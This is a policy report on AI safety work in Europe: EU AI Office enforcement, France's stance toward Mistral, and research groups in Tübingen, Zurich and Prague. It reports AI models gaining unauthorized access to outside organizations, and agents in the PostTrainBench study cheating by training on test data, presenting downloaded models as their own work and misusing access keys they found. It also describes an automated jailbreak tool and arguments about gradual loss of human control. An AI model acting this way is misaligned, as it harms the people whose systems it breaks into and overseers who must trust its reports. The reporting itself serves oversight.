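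The citizenship rule excludes British, Swiss and Serbian applicants. Nationality may also matter among EU citizens. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubted there was a formal quota but thought there was a political wish for balance among nationalities. A footnote in the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026) refers to a list of underrepresented member states, so candidates from those states may sometimes have an advantage.

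### Secondments, panels and tenders

People can also contribute without joining the staff.

| Route | Who can use it | Terms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconded national expert | Mainly public officials with three years' experience | Often two years; home employer pays the salary | Government must submit the application |
| Scientific Panel | Independent experts | Two-year term | 60 seats, filled in June 2026 |
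| Advisory Forum | Companies and civil society | Two-year term | Advice only |
| Evaluation tender | Firms, nonprofits and universities, often in groups | Fixed contract | Heavy paperwork |
| Public consultation | Anyone | Unpaid | Commission can ignore the comments |
| Signatory Taskforce | Companies that signed the Code | Meets at least once a year | Closed to civil society |

Secondment is probably the most neglected of these routes. The requirements in the table come from the European Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2025), for a job in the Office's innovation policy unit. The Commission accepts people from universities and independent research institutes only as an exception, so a nonprofit usually can't send its own researcher. But a group in Bratislava that has trained a few civil servants could suggest one of them to the ministry when a vacancy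 comes up. The official would return with two years of experience and contacts in Brussels.

The Scientific Panel advises the Office on how to test models and which ones pose systemic risks, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Act also lets the panel formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. Some of the Office's most senior scientific advice comes from the British hub. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a longtime Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, and the Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a professor at Oxford. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, is known for his work at The Future Society, a policy nonprofit.

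The Commission put off rules on paying the panel, among other measures, in early 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Delays like this favor professors with a university salary over independent researchers.

Tenders suit organizations that already know how to test models. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided into six contracts. Five covered specific risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents. A new group would struggle to win a contract alone, but it could join a larger bidder as the specialist in a language or a type of risk.

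The Signatory Taskforce gives companies a channel that outsiders don't have for commenting on draft guidance and discussing with the Office how to apply the Code. The Office publishes only high-level summaries of the meetings. Civil society members of the Advisory Forum also get regular briefings, but they share the forum with business and have no equivalent meeting of their own.

### How outside testing got into the Code

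Independent experts wrote the Code, with comments from about 1,000 participants. They published the first of three drafts in November 2024 and the final text in July 2025. Matthias Samwald in Vienna, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups on safety and security. Staff of safety organizations also took part. *Charles Martinet*, a profile of the head of policy at the French safety organization CeSIA, lists him as an independent expert in the process.

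The rules on outside testing illustrate what the safety community gained and lost. The first draft called for companies to allow independent experts to assess their models where appropriate, which left companies much discretion. Under the third draft, a company releasing a model with systemic risk would normally have to get outsiders to assess those risks first, including by testing the model.

The final text kept the requirement for outside testing before release. It also requires companies to give some outside evaluators free access to released models, including versions with few safeguards. This is a gain because safeguards can hide what a model can do. But the text narrowed the outsiders' required role from assessing risks more broadly to testing the model. A company can also skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches for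 qualified evaluators and can't find any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a search.

Google was among the companies that objected to outside testing during the drafting. The published drafts don't show whose comments led to which change, so they give no basis for crediting or blaming any one group for the result.

Safety organizations outside the hubs can make the second exception harder to claim by answering companies' calls for evaluators. A company can hardly say it found no qualified evaluators if a competent team in Prague or Tallinn has applied.

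### The policy organizations and their recruits

A fairly small group of nonprofits follows the Office closely. The Future of Life Institute's EU team publishes a newsletter on the AI Act every two weeks and runs a website that it says serves more than 60,000 professionals a week. It also comments on draft rules, as in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The newsletter is an easy way to become useful, since officials and company lawyers need the same information as activists.

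The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has focused on the Office's capacity. It puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million, compared with £100 million for Britain's institute at its start. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, helped organize a letter in July 2026 urging the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet, its policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

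The Future Society, CeSIA and the Swiss group Pour Demain sent national leaders another letter in November, which Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They asked the EU to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the toughest duties rely on companies' own reports, so the EU would need its own ways to check, for example, how much computing power a company had used or whether its test results were accurate. This is probably their most useful proposal, because technical people could start on it now.

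Fellowships supply these organizations with junior staff. Talos, the best known, combines online study with time in Brussels and, for some fellows, several months at a think tank. There seems to be no independent count of where its alumni work. A funder should ask how many have paid AI policy jobs a year after the program, not counting placements Talos arranged, and how many work for the AI Office or a national ministry.

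A fellowship alone is seldom enough. Before CeSIA, Martinet worked at France's economy ministry and the European Parliament, and spent a summer at the Centre for the Governance of AI. A national group can help its members get similar experience by pointing them to ministry internships at home, which are often open to people who couldn't afford an unpaid period in Brussels.

### The first four months of enforcement

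The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the Office very cooperative before the requests, which showed that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Companies whose models posed systemic risks got extra questions.

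In October Virkkunen revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, connects the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The Office reportedly sent them because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or new ones.

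By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information on the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. There was still no public sign of a fine or an order to change or withdraw a model.

Four months is a short time for a regulator, and EU competition cases often take years. But the incidents showed how much the Office depends on the companies. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). This is embarrassing for the EU because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents, even if that duty turns out not to cover a model in testing.

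### Can the Office become strong enough?

The Office has been slow to hire. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticized the Office for having neither a head of safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up. Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024, but the job was still empty in autumn 2025. Candidates often took other work while they waited. At least two staff members left for the UK institute in 2025, which had about 250 employees by then, around 90 of them technical.

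Higher pay would help with some of this, but Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface pointed to the deeper problem that few Europeans have the necessary technical skills, and many of those with the skills move to the US or prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels. Training more people in Europe is therefore more useful to the Office than to an AI company, which can recruit from anywhere. Applicants also don't all need to be outstanding machine learning researchers.

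Critics want the Office to have far more staff than it is likely to get. The German MEP Axel Voss argued in 2024 that the safety and compliance units should have at least 200 people. Eight think tanks later asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The two units had 72 staff in July 2026 and would have about 112 if the budget funded all 40 new posts and nobody left.

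Even so, only a few companies make the most capable models, and Touzet wants the Office to concentrate on them. If half of the 72 staff did so, each of six companies would have six officials watching it. Six people can read a company's documents and ask hard questions, but they would need outside help to test every new model thoroughly.

Industry lobbying is another reason for doubt. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, estimated in 2025 that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying the EU and had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists. The safety groups in Brussels probably employ a few dozen people. They have the best chance of influencing policy on technical questions, where an official may need an answer from outside industry, and a much smaller chance when heads of government are worried about competitiveness.

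That worry has grown. France tried to weaken the Act before it passed, and the Omnibus shows that governments are willing to postpone large parts of it. President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. In September 2026 the Commission's leaders had still not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly. Voss, an ally of the Commission's president, said publicly that enforcement wasn't at the level he wanted.

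Brussels is still the best place in continental Europe for a safety specialist who wants to affect the leading companies directly. One hire adds more than 1% to the staff of the two enforcement units, and the Omnibus has so far left intact the rules those units enforce. But the specialists can only establish that a company broke the rules. The Commission decides whether to fine it, and its leaders also have to consider how Washington might retaliate.

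## Working alongside a national champion: France

Safety groups in Paris have to persuade a government that wants Mistral AI to succeed. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in April 2023, and it soon became Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models, many of them open-weight. Mistral is France's national champion in AI, a domestic company that the government promotes and protects as its contender in a strategic industry. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. Ministers are therefore likely to ask how any proposed safety rule would affect Mistral.

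### The fight over the AI Act

The AI Act began as a law about uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was by then an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. In June 2023 he helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the draft would make Europe less competitive.

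That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, publicly made a similar case. He compared a model to a programming language, which nobody regulates just because people can write malware in it, and argued that the law should cover finished products instead. Regulating products makes sense for a bank's credit-scoring tool, where the harm depends on how the bank uses it, but works less well for an open-weight model, which people can download and misuse without going through a product maker.

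The negotiators' December deal kept binding rules for models, with lighter duties for many open models. Macron complained a few days later that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced, but France voted for the Act in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. This annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would keep Europe independent of American technology companies.

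France's position was close to Mistral's, and Mistral had a former minister speaking for it, which is rare for a startup. But the government also had its own reasons for wanting a French AI industry, so the similarity doesn't show how much Mistral's lobbying achieved.

### The 2025 summit and INESIA

France announced INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on January 31, 2025, ten days before it hosted the AI Action Summit. INESIA coordinates four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of data scientists who help the state regulate digital platforms. The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry steer the institute.

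The government created no new legal entity for INESIA, so it was quick and cheap to start and could draw on people who already tested software for a living. But this also means that a researcher who wants to work on INESIA's projects probably has to get a job at one of the four bodies, and that those projects compete with each body's other work. The economy ministry's role as joint supervisor is also awkward, because it promotes French AI companies.

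At the summit, investment got far more attention than safety. Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, mostly private money for data centers. The United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield were among the largest contributors. He also promised to simplify European rules. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

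In Seoul in May 2024, Mistral and other companies promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks by the Paris summit. Mistral, which is based in Paris, missed that deadline, so its voluntary promises are weak evidence of what it will do.

### The safety organizations in Paris

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, grew out of the student organization EffiSciences in 2024 and had fewer than a dozen staff that December. It teaches, does research and advises policymakers. Its founders had already set up an AI safety seminar that students at the École normale supérieure and in a leading master's program in machine learning could take for credit. Organizers elsewhere may find this the easiest part of the French approach to copy. A course for credit reaches students who would never come to a reading group, and the university's approval makes the subject more respectable to ministries.

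CeSIA's technical work includes testing the filters that companies put around their models to catch harmful requests. Its researchers found that asking a good general-purpose model whether a request was harmful worked much better than several specialized filters on the market. A small team could do this work because it required no access to unreleased models, and the result is useful to any public body about to buy a filter.

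The center also uses opinion polls, including one by the French firm OpinionWay. A poll gives journalists a number to report and politicians evidence that voters care, but what the number means depends largely on the wording. Most people will agree that dangerous AI needs rules, so a minister would learn more from a poll that asked whether they would accept those rules even if French companies were slowed down.

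SaferAI works more narrowly on risk management, the discipline that nuclear power and aviation use to decide which risks are acceptable and to check that safeguards work. It helps write European technical standards and grades AI companies on how well they manage risk. In its first ratings, in October 2024, Mistral ranked near the bottom, with almost no points. In the July 2025 edition, the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, got only about a third of the possible points. The ratings are based on what companies publish, so a company with good but unpublished procedures would score badly. Still, journalists can report on a low score, and the company can use it to see what to fix.

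PRISM Eval is a startup that tests models by attacking them. Its automated tool keeps rewording harmful requests until a model complies. In results the company presented around the Paris summit, the tool broke through the safeguards of 37 of 41 models. More usefully, PRISM Eval estimated how many attempts each model took on average, and the hardest took over 300 times as many as the easiest. Customers can pay for such tests, so the company depends less on donors than a nonprofit does. But AI developers are also potential customers, and the company could be tempted to go easy on them.

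Pause IA is the French branch of PauseAI, a movement that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Its volunteers demonstrate, hand out leaflets and write to members of parliament. It can say publicly that companies, including Mistral, should stop. Saying so would hurt an organization that hopes to advise INESIA. Pause IA's position can make CeSIA and SaferAI look moderate, or it can lead officials to lump all three together. No study seems to have measured which happens in France.

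It is fairly easy to check that these organizations taught a course or tested 41 models. Claims that they influenced policy are harder to verify, because officials rarely explain whose advice they followed.

### The call for red lines

CeSIA's most visible project abroad has been the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which it organized with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on bans on certain AI behaviors and uses, with ways to enforce them. Its examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval.

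The organizers collected signatures privately before publishing the call. When the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, it already had more than 200 prominent supporters, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and some employees of leading AI companies. The text left governments to decide the exact red lines. This probably made it easier to sign, since people who disagreed about which risks mattered most could still agree that there should be limits.

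Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. By early December 2026, with less than a month left, governments had not agreed on any enforceable red lines.

The closest they came was in September 2026, when the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a declaration that the most advanced AI must stay under human control. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders of more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Spain and Canada. They asked for safety tests before release and independent evaluations, and proposed looking into an international oversight mechanism. These demands overlap with those of the red lines campaign, but other safety groups had been making similar ones for years, so the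 overlap doesn't show that the campaign led to the declaration. France, the home of the campaign's lead organizer, didn't sign, though Le Monde Informatique points out that this doesn't mean it opposed the principle.

### France takes up safety in 2026

Two days after the Finnish declaration, the Security Council met to discuss AI at the request of France, which held the council's presidency that month. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took part. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, says he called the meeting because models from the two companies had broken into other organizations' systems that summer. One victim was Hugging Face, which Barrot describes as Franco-American.

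On October 14, Macron met with senior ministers and military chiefs in a defense council devoted entirely to AI. Parliament was moving more slowly. According to *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026), the full National Assembly had still not debated a cybersecurity law that the EU had wanted in place almost two years earlier.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, after Macron had brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in person and by video. These are its main promises, from the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

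| Subject | Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework, with non-sensitive results in a shared public repository | Who will run it and by when |
| Outside testing | Developers will support independent evaluators | Applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers will be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use | When they would have to do so |
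| Open-weight models | Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards | What anyone will do about it |
| Incidents | Governments and companies will share warnings about serious incidents | Whether this needs a new international mechanism |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation | Which laws would have to change |

The shutdown promise is the most valuable because it also applies before release, where the AI Act is weakest. The wording on open-weight models is the weakest part of the Call and matters most for Mistral. The Call contains no penalties and, as *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes, sets no shared limits on risk, so two companies could both keep their promises while accepting very different levels of danger.

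The list of supporters changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face are on both lists, while the Japanese company Sakana AI is only on the Canadian one. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions.

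Two French safety groups, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, signed the Call. (Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect is also a founder of PRISM Eval.) CeSIA was not among the civil society signatories on the Canadian list and told the press that the Call lacked teeth. Both responses seem useful, because a signatory is more likely to be invited when governments work out the evaluation framework, and a critic can point out later that nothing has happened.

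### The European Future AI Initiative

Less than a month later, Macron was again talking about winning. On December 2, France launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a joint research laboratory, with Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The European Commission is also involved. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the laboratory as a nonprofit and reports that governments will contribute computing capacity, while private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The higher figure may include the value of the public computing time.

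The private money comes to €160 million a year, which is little by the standards of frontier AI. The Dutch chip equipment maker ASML made a single investment of €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025. But €160 million a year would be a lot for AI safety. If EFAI spent just 2% of it on safety, the resulting €3.2 million a year could fund a team of perhaps 20 to 30 people. A nonprofit laboratory with public backing could become the anchor institution that safety researchers in most of continental Europe lack. It is unclear whether EFAI plans any safety research, and a good time for CeSIA and similar groups to ask is before it hires its first staff.

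Mistral's importance to the government was obvious at the Paris conference where EFAI was announced. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists Mistral's joint projects with ASML on computing capacity, with Airbus on low-emission aircraft, and with BMW and Siemens on vehicle design. Macron told the audience, "we can win this race and we want to win this race".

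### Mistral's case against the safety debate

Mensch thinks talk of extreme risk mainly helps the companies that are already ahead. He described OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for regulation as "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) meant to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). In September 2026 he also accused American laboratories of using the safety debate to hide their negligence. On this view, the summer's incidents happened because particular companies were careless, and new rules would punish competitors who had done nothing wrong. Mistral also argues that open-weight models are good for security because outsiders can inspect them and customers don't have to depend on a foreign supplier.

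Some of this is convincing. Large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones, and a licensing system that OpenAI helped design might well suit OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack does look like poor containment by one company.

If companies are hiding negligence, that is a reason for independent tests and mandatory incident reports, which the safety groups have long wanted. The groups are also tough on American laboratories. SaferAI gives them poor marks, and CeSIA helped write the November letter calling for tougher EU enforcement. A rule can spare small companies by applying only above a certain level of computing power or capability, as the AI Act does.

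Mistral's safety record is another weak point. In May 2025 the American company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's image-reading models were about 60 times more likely than leading American ones to produce text about child sexual exploitation. Enkrypt sells safety products, so it had an interest in finding problems, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. Releasing models openly helps outsiders find such failures, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

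Mistral's actions have been less hostile to rules than its chief executive's speeches. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act, but that same month Mistral agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice. It has now signed the Paris Call. A safety group can probably get further by asking Mistral to keep specific promises than by arguing with Mensch about extinction.

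### What changed French policy?

The change between 2025 and 2026 was real but limited. France put loss of control on the agenda of the Security Council and got Mistral, its national champion, to sign a text that names the risk. But France is still in the race for more capable AI, and it hasn't accepted any new obligation that would be expensive for the company.

The incidents are the best-supported explanation. Barrot names them as the reason for the Security Council meeting, and the timing fits, since the attack on Hugging Face was in July and the meeting in September. But his account is a minister's public justification, written after the event. The incidents alone also don't explain France's response, since it could have left the matter to the EU AI Office.

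Concern about sovereignty probably did much to shape the response. Unlike Britain, France had no early access to Anthropic's Mythos, so it had to rely on others to judge a model that might threaten its networks. At the December conference, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Independent testing and a European laboratory both reduce this dependence. They also place little burden on Mistral, which may be why France could support both safety and its national champion.

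Foreign pressure is harder to assess. Germany and Spain signed a Finnish declaration that France did not. Seven weeks later France had its own declaration, which Britain and Japan joined after staying out of the Finnish one. Rivalry over who leads on AI diplomacy would explain this well, but so would a preference for a text that companies could also sign. American pressure presumably worked in the other direction.

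A cyberattack in October may also have made ministers more receptive. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that France blamed Iran for sabotaging refrigeration at about 700 shops. The article does not suggest that the attackers used AI, and the Security Council meeting had already taken place.

There is little direct evidence that advocacy influenced the Call. CeSIA had raised similar concerns at the UN a year before Barrot did, and SaferAI and Miailhe were close enough to the Paris talks to sign on the first day. The groups may have supplied ideas and vocabulary that officials needed once the incidents made the subject urgent. That would be a valuable contribution, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether officials had instead taken the ideas from the British institute or from Yoshua Bengio, whose organization LawZero also signed. Interviews with the officials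 who drafted the Call could help settle this, and a funder thinking of copying the French approach should pay for some.

A better test of the groups' advocacy would be whether they can win a measure that places a burden on the government or Mistral, such as a dedicated budget for INESIA or a duty to test open-weight models before release. They may have to start again with new officials to get either one, because France elects a president in April 2027 and Macron can't run for a third consecutive term.

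## Research groups and advocacy in Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Central Europe

People in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands have tried to advance AI safety through university posts, an independent research group, diplomacy and public campaigning. None of the three countries has an AI company that shapes policy the way Mistral does in France, and none of their governments seems to have an AI safety institute like Britain's. The costs below are rough, and those for university and independent research are estimates based on typical salaries.

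| Route | Cost | Time to a first result | Common way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group of six | About €500,000 a year | 6–12 months once the leader has a post | The leader's contract ends, or the best students leave |
| Independent group of five | €300,000–400,000 a year | 2–3 years | A key person or donor leaves |
| Diplomacy | At least $700,000 a year for a small institute | 2–5 years | Governments agree on a text that binds nobody |
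| Campaigning | Mostly volunteers' time | Weeks for a protest, unknown for a law | Few people turn up |

### University posts in Tübingen and Zurich

Tübingen, a small university city near Stuttgart, probably has the strongest group of academic safety researchers in Germany. Its ELLIS Institute, which does basic research on AI, started with €100 million from a private foundation. Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen* introduces three group leaders who arrived in autumn 2025. Two, Maksym Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi, work on safety. All three also belong to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, so they can run their own groups without first becoming professors.

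Outside donors pay for much of the growth. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Coefficient Giving* announces a $1 million grant for Maksym Andriushchenko's research on autonomous agents, and Schmidt Sciences' *Maksym Andriushchenko* lists him in its program on trustworthy AI. Employing a doctoral student in Germany costs roughly €75,000 a year, so $1 million would pay for about three students for four years.

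Within about six months, Andriushchenko's group had results from PostTrainBench, its test of whether AI agents can do part of an AI company's own work. Each agent got a small "base" model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, and had ten hours on one powerful chip to train it for a particular benchmark. The agents could search the web and choose their own methods. The best agent brought the models to an average score of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained. On one narrow task, calling software functions correctly, a model trained by an agent scored 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version.

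Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model and presenting it as their own work, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The agents date from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones very likely score higher. The cheating matters more for safety than the scores do, because a company that lets agents train its next model has to be able to trust their reports.

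At ETH Zurich, Florian Tramèr's group studies how to attack AI systems. Open Philanthropy's *ETH Zurich LLM adversarial attacks benchmark* records $130,000 for a test of whether AI agents can defeat defenses described in the academic literature. Tramèr and colleagues published such a test, AutoAdvExBench, in 2025. Its defenses are meant to stop people from fooling image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture. One agent broke 75% of the defenses that the researchers had rewritten as tidy exercises, but only 13% of those in their original, messy research code. An agent with a stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the original defenses. A test made of tidy exercises can therefore badly overstate what an agent can do, and even rank two agents in the wrong order.

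Universities are also a good place for research that needs very little computing power. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines what happens when developers combine several imperfect safety techniques. If two techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail only 1% of the time, but if the failures have the same cause, the second technique adds nothing. Dung, a philosopher in Bochum, and Mai, a computer scientist in Bonn, compared seven techniques against seven causes of failure to see how much the techniques' failures overlap.

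This route's weakness is that German academic contracts below professor level are mostly temporary, and the law limits how long a researcher can stay on them. A group can disappear when its leader's contract ends. The hubs also attract people who already have good posts elsewhere. Andriushchenko supervises fellows for MATS, and MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko* lists a strong preference for Berkeley as their location and a weak one for London.

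### An independent group in Prague

Charles University hosts the Alignment of Complex Systems group, but private donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have funded it, so its members can choose questions that an ordinary department might find too speculative. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists five members, led by Jan Kulveit, and describes work that draws on fields including machine learning and ecology.

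The group started in 2022, and its best-known paper appeared in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue in six steps that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, and also simply by being needed. A government that lives on income tax has to care whether its citizens can work.
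3. If AI does the work, people are no longer needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too. A strike achieves little when the employer can run the factory without the strikers.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
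6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to influence decisions or even to feed themselves.

The economy is the clearest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Production follows what people want because they have wages to spend. A company that insists on human oversight would be slower than its competitors, and employing people involves taxes and safety rules that using AI doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers more dependent on it. At first, everyone could get richer while people's share of economic power shrank. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy.

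Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, made the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guessed that a catastrophe from gradual disempowerment was about ten times less likely than one caused by misaligned AI or by a few people seizing power. He argued that if AI systems do what their owners want, people can use them to invest savings and get political advice, and leaders can change course when they see that they are losing influence. He also thought that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, since people often decide badly.

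Kulveit replied that a ministry's AI will serve the ministry, whose interests can differ from those of the minister or the voters. For example, British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name for centuries, but the monarch no longer has much say in how the state spends the money. Another reader pointed out that English and French kings lost their power through wars and executions, which is closer to a sudden takeover than a gradual one.

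Competition is a better answer to Davidson than the argument about kings. In a comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might find cleverer threats and keep it going. The author was unsure which was more likely. Obedient AI is therefore not enough to rule out gradual disempowerment, but nobody has shown that disempowerment is likely, and Davidson's factor of ten is also a guess.

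The Prague group has influenced the debate far more than its size would suggest. *Position* (2025), a shorter version of the paper, appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. But the idea is hard to test, and the paper says nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A funder who wants measurable results within a year should probably choose a group like Tübingen's.

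### Diplomacy in Geneva

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance opened in 2021 in Geneva, where the United Nations has many offices and nearly every country has diplomats. It first worked on global catastrophes generally, then narrowed its focus to AI in 2023. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes how the institute briefs diplomats on frontier AI, trains them in English and French, demonstrates what current models can do and comments on drafts during negotiations. Clear briefings can be very useful to a small country's mission, where one person may follow AI along with several other subjects.

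The institute's early funding shows how financially risky this work can be. EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists about $1.2 million in funding by July 2022, including $820,000 from FTX's Future Fund. FTX collapsed four months later. The institute survived, and Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance general support* later recorded $1.46 million in funding over two years.

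The Simon Institute's most visible work has been on the UN's scientific panel on AI. It recommended how the panel should be designed and ran workshops for negotiators. According to the United Nations, the panel has 40 members from every region, and its first report was due to go to governments at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Many governments and organizations helped shape the panel, so it is hard to say which of its features came from the institute.

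### The summit planned for June 2027

Switzerland will host the next global AI summit on June 21 and 22, 2027. The Swiss Federal Council's two priorities for the summit are prosperity for all and the safe and trustworthy use of AI (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations, and expects the main event to cost about CHF 6 million.

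Extreme risks are not yet firmly on the agenda. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, warned of surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. But he was speaking for about 40 countries, so he may have left out concerns that only some of them share.

*New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026), from the Swiss organization ICT4Peace, calls for a global compact with minimum safeguards against AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction and against irreversible loss of human control. The compact would build on measures governments are already adopting, such as tests before release and incident reports, and wouldn't need a new world regulator. This makes it more realistic than a treaty, but governments could also more easily sign it without changing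 anything.

The other proposal comes from Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament. In *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026) wants Geneva to host negotiations on international rules for dangerous AI, as Basel does for large banks. He also wants the national institute that tests products for cybersecurity to become an independent testing body for AI. Members of every parliamentary group backed a motion asking for more ambition and money, and the government has recommended accepting it. The testing body would be more valuable to local researchers than the negotiations, because it would still employ people after the negotiations ended.

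Small organizations have had a real chance to take part in preparations for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* counts 55 written submissions to a consultation on the summit's aims, few enough that officials could easily have read them all. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) invites groups to announce their own events in the months before the summit. A group in Zurich or Prague could use such an event to show officials a working safety test.

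Promises made at a good summit can still go unfulfilled. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* points out that each host sets its own agenda and that the series has no permanent staff to follow up on promises. Anyone who gets a promise into the Geneva text should therefore also find a ministry or institute willing to carry it out.

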